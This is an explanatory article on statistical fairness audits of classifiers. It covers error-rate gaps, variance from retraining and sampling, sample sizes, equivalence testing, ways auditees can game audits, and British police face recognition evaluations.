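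Precision matters when somebody acts on positive labels as if they were equally reliable for everyone. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) mention a Dutch system for childcare benefits that was much more likely to accuse immigrants of fraud. The FPR is an innocent parent's risk of being accused, while precision is the share of parents on a caseworker's list of accusations who committed fraud. If precision were 75% for one group and 60% for another, a caseworker who treated every accusation alike would pursue innocent parents in 25% of cases in the first group and 40% in the second.

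Many systems, such as toxicity detectors, cause more than one of these harms, so their auditors should report the false positive and false negative gaps separately. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* finds that fairness conclusions vary with the metric, the decision threshold and the definition of the groups, and proposes an index of how much the metrics disagree. The index can show that a favourable figure depends on one metric, but not which error matters, because that depends on what happens to people after they get a label.

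### One model or a procedure that will run again

If an organisation deploys one model and keeps it, its auditor needs to estimate that model's gap in the population, with an interval for sampling noise, and can do so without further training runs. If the organisation will retrain the model every month, the auditor also needs repeated training runs to measure how much the gap changes from one model to the next.

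Zhang and Chu measured variation from retraining and from sampling on the same audits. They retrained a small neural network once with a new seed on each of four tasks (income, employment, mortgages and readmission). Between 3.4% and 8.0% of the predicted labels changed, and gaps moved by up to 5.9 points. No gap or ratio moved by more than 1.1 times the width of its 95% sampling interval. Six of the 60 audit verdicts changed, all from tests of whether a gap was significant or negligible. None of the verdicts on whether a measured gap was below 5 points changed, but one new seed per task is weak evidence of how often they would.

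Repeated runs are even more necessary when comparing two procedures. Barrainkua and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on German Credit, both corrected with Hardt and colleagues' method. In a published 10-fold cross-validation, the first had higher accuracy (0.71 against 0.61) and a smaller TPR gap (0.11 against 0.15). Barrainkua and colleagues repeated the cross-validation 10,000 times with different splits and treated differences of up to one point as negligible. The first classifier was better overall in only 46% of repetitions. In 32%, it was more accurate but had the larger TPR gap.

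### The audit in steps

1. **Fix the decision rule, the groups, the metric and the tolerance before looking at any results.** The rule should be the one the organisation will use. If a programme has a fixed number of places, for instance, every run should label that number of people positive. Zhang and Chu found that this matters for the readmission task. When they ran the same models with cheaper, less precise arithmetic and a fixed score cut-off, three pass-or-fail verdicts changed. When each version flagged its own top 10%, only one did.

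2. **Report the counts behind every rate.** Zhang and Chu computed error rates only for groups with at least 100 test records, 30 positives and 30 negatives. A minimum like this can change the result completely. In an evaluation on COMPAS with six racial groups, Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, reports an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the highest possible value. Without the groups that had fewer than 30 test records, it was 0.296. The auditor should still publish the counts for the groups below the minimum, since a model may treat them badly too.

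3. **Bootstrap the test set to estimate sampling noise.** Keep the models fixed, redraw the test set at least 1,000 times, and recompute the gap each time. If some people have several records, the auditor should redraw people and not records. In the readmission data, 13,998 patients accounted for 19,938 hospital stays, and redrawing patients made the intervals up to 1.7 times as wide.

4. **Retrain on resampled data and with new seeds.** Set the test cases aside first, so that nobody appears in both sets. One workable design has ten bootstrapped training sets and two seeds for each, which gives 20 models. The later epochs of a single run can replace some of these only where a developer has checked that they vary like separate runs. Corrections applied after training need a seed as well. Narla found that a widely used correction from the Fairlearn toolkit gave different results in otherwise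 identical runs, because it assigns some labels at random and its own seed was not set.

5. **Separate the two variances.** The bootstrap in step 3 gives the sampling variance of the gap, and the variance across the 20 models on the unchanged test set gives the run-to-run variance. Jordan's method can estimate how much of the latter would remain with an unlimited test set.

6. **Report the mean of the signed gap, its standard deviation across runs, and the share of runs beyond the tolerance.** The mean estimates the persistent gap, and the other two show what a single model might do.

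The design in step 4 also separates the effect of the training data from that of the seed. Suppose the variance between the gaps of two models trained on the same data averages 1.4, and the means of the ten pairs have a variance of 3.3. Averaging two seeds leaves half of the seed variance, 0.7, in each mean, so the training data account for 3.3 − 0.7 = 2.6. The total variance is then 2.6 + 1.4 = 4.0, which is a standard deviation of 2 points. About two thirds of that variance comes from the data.

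Suppose the 20 models have a mean FNR gap of +6 points with this standard deviation, and the sampling error is 2.6 points, as in the 10,000-person example. The margin depends on what the auditor wants to know. The table assumes that the differences between runs are real and that all runs share the same sampling error.

| Quantity | Variances that count | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of one deployed model | 2.6² | ±5.1 |
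| Mean gap of the procedure, from 20 runs | 2.6² + 2²/20 | ±5.2 |
| Mean gap of the procedure, from 100 runs | 2.6² + 2²/100 | ±5.1 |
| Gap of the next model | 2.6² + 2² + 2²/20 | ±6.5 |

Eighty further runs narrow the margin for the mean by less than 0.1 points.

The number of runs matters more for estimating the spread. If the gaps follow a normal distribution and five runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 1.2 and 5.7 points. With 20 runs and the same observed standard deviation, the range is 1.5 to 2.9 points. The share of runs that exceed the tolerance is also uncertain. If 14 of 20 models exceed it, the long-run share could be from about 48% to 85%.

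An organisation that retrains has to repeat the measurement. Narla proposes a monitor to catch moderate gaps that persist. Each period, it adds the amount by which the demographic parity gap exceeds 11 points to a running total, and it raises an alert once the total passes 10. A steady gap of 15 points would trigger an alert in the third period. Narla tested this only on a simulated shift, and small groups would cause false alarms. If a small group gave the gap a standard error of 15 points in each period, the gap's absolute value would average 12 points even with no true difference.

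### How many people an audit needs

The standard errors given earlier also determine how large a test set must be. To detect a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in the rate's denominator. With 80% power, the auditor would find a true difference of this size in four out of five audits. For false negative rates of 30% and 35%, this gives 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 truly positive people per group.

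| Five-point gap | Cases needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| FNR, 30% against 35% | 1,370 truly positive | 6,900 |
| Precision, 75% against 70% | 1,250 labelled positive | 6,200 |
| Accuracy, 84% against 79% | 940 | 940 |
| FPR, 10% against 15% | 680 truly negative | 850 |

The last column assumes that 20% of each group are truly positive and that the classifier labels 20% positive. Detecting the FNR gap then requires about seven times as many people as detecting the accuracy gap. The precision gap requires almost as many as the FNR gap, and the FPR gap requires fewer than the accuracy gap. Detecting gaps half as large would require about four times as many cases.

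In the 10,000-person example, group B has 400 positives. If the true FNRs were 30% for group A and 35% for group B, an auditor would find a statistically significant gap only about half the time.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reached a similar conclusion in a case study of juvenile reoffending. Results for small test groups were often too uncertain to support a claim of either fairness or unfairness, even after the researchers excluded groups below a minimum size. They argue that broad representation matters at least as much in the test set as in the training set.

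An auditor who cares about the FNR can collect less data by sampling truly positive people directly. The FNR depends only on them, so 1,370 randomly chosen positives from each group are enough, and the auditor doesn't have to collect the 5,500 negatives. Accuracy and precision measured on such a sample would need reweighting. Copying existing test records doesn't help. Barrainkua and colleagues kept 5% of a test set from Adult and duplicated those records until the set was back to its original size. The uncertainty appeared to shrink, but the estimates did not necessarily get closer to those from the full test set.

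### Why no significant gap is not parity

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true gap were zero. With a small test set, almost no measured gap would be surprising, so a developer could pass by collecting too little data. Suppose an auditor measures an FNR gap of 2 points with a standard error of 2.6. The gap is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from −3.1 to +7.1, so the data are compatible with a gap of 7 points.

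In an *equivalence test*, the auditor sets a tolerance, such as 5 points in either direction, and assumes the gap exceeds it unless the data show otherwise. Zhang and Chu use two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above +5 points and one to rule out a gap below −5. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance. If the interval lies entirely outside, the auditor has shown a violation.

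| Measured FNR gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Result at a tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 2.6 | +5.7 to +14.3 | Gap exceeds the tolerance |
| +2 | 2.6 | −2.3 to +6.3 | Unsettled |
| +3 | 1.0 | +1.4 to +4.6 | Gap is within the tolerance |

The gap in the third row is significantly different from zero but small enough to pass. The gap in the second row is not significantly different from zero, but it could still be too large to pass.

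Showing near-parity requires a large sample. If both groups' FNRs are really 30%, an equivalence test with a 5-point tolerance needs about 1,440 positives per group for 80% power. If the true rates are 30% and 32%, it needs about 2,940, because the true gap is closer to the limit. Choosing the tolerance requires a judgement about harm that can't be derived from statistics. Zhang and Chu describe their 5 points as a diagnostic criterion, not a standard of fairness.

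Unsettled verdicts are also the most likely to change for trivial reasons. Zhang and Chu ran fixed models with arithmetic that takes less compute and compared the measured gaps with the 5-point limit. Of the 17 verdicts whose sampling interval contained the limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. They found an exception at a different decision threshold, so the pattern doesn't always hold, but it is a good reason to publish "unsettled" as a result instead of forcing a pass or a fail.

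Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false flag. With 26 independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false flag is 74% even if no group's gap exceeds the tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated audits of 26 groups, using several different tests of whether a group's disparity exceeded a stated tolerance. It applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false flags among all flagged groups, to the results of each test. Two of the tests still produced far too many false flags at the simulated group sizes because they were unreliable in small groups even before the correction. Auditors who correct for multiple tests therefore still need a reliable test for each group.

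### How an auditee can exploit the variation

Suppose a training procedure produces models with a mean FNR gap of 6 points and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. A developer trains 20 models and submits the one with the smallest gap. If the gaps are normally distributed, the smallest of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, or about 2.3 points. If the audit allows a gap of up to 3 points, a single run would pass about 7% of the time, and the best of 20 would pass about 75%.

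This advantage will carry over to new data only to the extent that the runs reflect real differences between the models. If half of the variance comes from real differences and half from a chance fit to these test cases, the chosen model's gap on new data will average 4.1 points. If all of it comes from chance, as was nearly true of the clinical classifiers described earlier, the gap will average 6 points.

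A developer can honestly choose the fairest run, because the real part of its advantage benefits people. But it is misleading to report the gap measured on the same data that guided the choice. An auditor should therefore ask how many models the developer trained, request the gaps for all of them, and measure the chosen model on test cases the developer has never seen.

A developer can also leave the model alone and change how to evaluate it. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern explored this with a *multiverse analysis*, which repeats an analysis under every plausible combination of choices. Using census data, they trained models to predict who has public health insurance, with 61,440 combinations of design choices. They then evaluated every model in 28 ways, which came from three decisions:

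- whether to compare white people with everyone else, or to take the largest difference between any two racial groups
- whether to drop from the test set the groups that the developer had excluded from training
- whether to use the full test set or one of six subsets, such as only Los Angeles or only US citizens.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern evaluated each model in 28 ways. For 94.51% of the models, the equalized odds difference, which ranges from 0 to 1, varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. Two models they examined in detail scored 0.638 and 1.000 under the standard evaluation, but both could reach a perfect 0 under other evaluations. They use the term *fairness hacking* for choosing an evaluation because it makes a model look fairer.

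Much of this wide range probably comes from tiny groups. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data, and the largest difference between any two groups can come close to 1 because of one person's label. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of a large disparity in the population. The low scores are no more trustworthy, because combining all minorities into one group can hide a disparity that affects only some of them.

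Dropping small groups is sensible when it removes noise, as in Narla's COMPAS evaluation, but it can also hide a disparity, and the resulting figure looks the same in both cases. If auditors fix the rule for dropping groups in advance, they can't choose it for the result it gives. A multiverse analysis shows readers how much the result depends on that rule.

An auditee could also choose how the computer carries out the arithmetic, picking a configuration because it passes. At a tolerance of 5 points, the compressed language model described earlier passed tests of demographic parity and equalized odds that the original had failed, even though most of the improvement came from labelling more people positive. Zhang and Chu therefore recommend that the auditor name the permitted configurations before scoring and report the full range of results.

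### Face recognition in British policing

Official audits of face recognition report error rates by group, and their results depend heavily on the setting and on how they are worded. In October 2025, the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, evaluated the Cognitec search algorithm for the interior ministry (the Home Office) in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). British police use such software to compare a suspect's picture with custody photos in the Police National Database. According to the news site DIGIT, the laboratory found a false positive identification rate of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. This rate corresponds to the FPR because it counts false matches among people who should have none.

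These figures apply to a lower accuracy setting, as Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* notes. The setting was disputed, and police forces had successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. An audit at the stricter setting would not have described the searches police wanted to run.

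The official statements express uncertainty as statistical significance, which doesn't tell readers the largest gap consistent with the data. The Home Office told Eastern Eye that a replacement algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says that police can use the replacement at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, a test of software that scans passers-by, examined differences between groups at three match thresholds and reports that those at 55 and 63 were not statistically significant.

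For rare errors, that gap can be large in relative terms. A few hundred people per group would be enough to detect a difference as big as 4.0% against 0.04%. But if a stricter setting gave the two groups false positive rates of 0.04% and 0.12%, then by the formula above, an auditor would need about 19,600 people per group, none of them in the database, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An equivalence test or an interval for the ratio of the two rates would show whether the audit was large enough to rule out a threefold difference.

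*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leading algorithms in the US government's face recognition tests have changed places, while differences between demographic groups persist. Britain's police inspectorate warned in November 2026 that the algorithm for searching stored images was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian article.

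The inspectors also found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, not evidence. An investigator looking at a match most needs to know the software's precision, the share of matches that show the right person. Precision can't be calculated from the false positive rate alone, because it also depends on how many of the people police search for are in the database and how often the software finds them. An audit of such a system should therefore report precision for each group alongside the two error rates, using searches that resemble those the police actually make.
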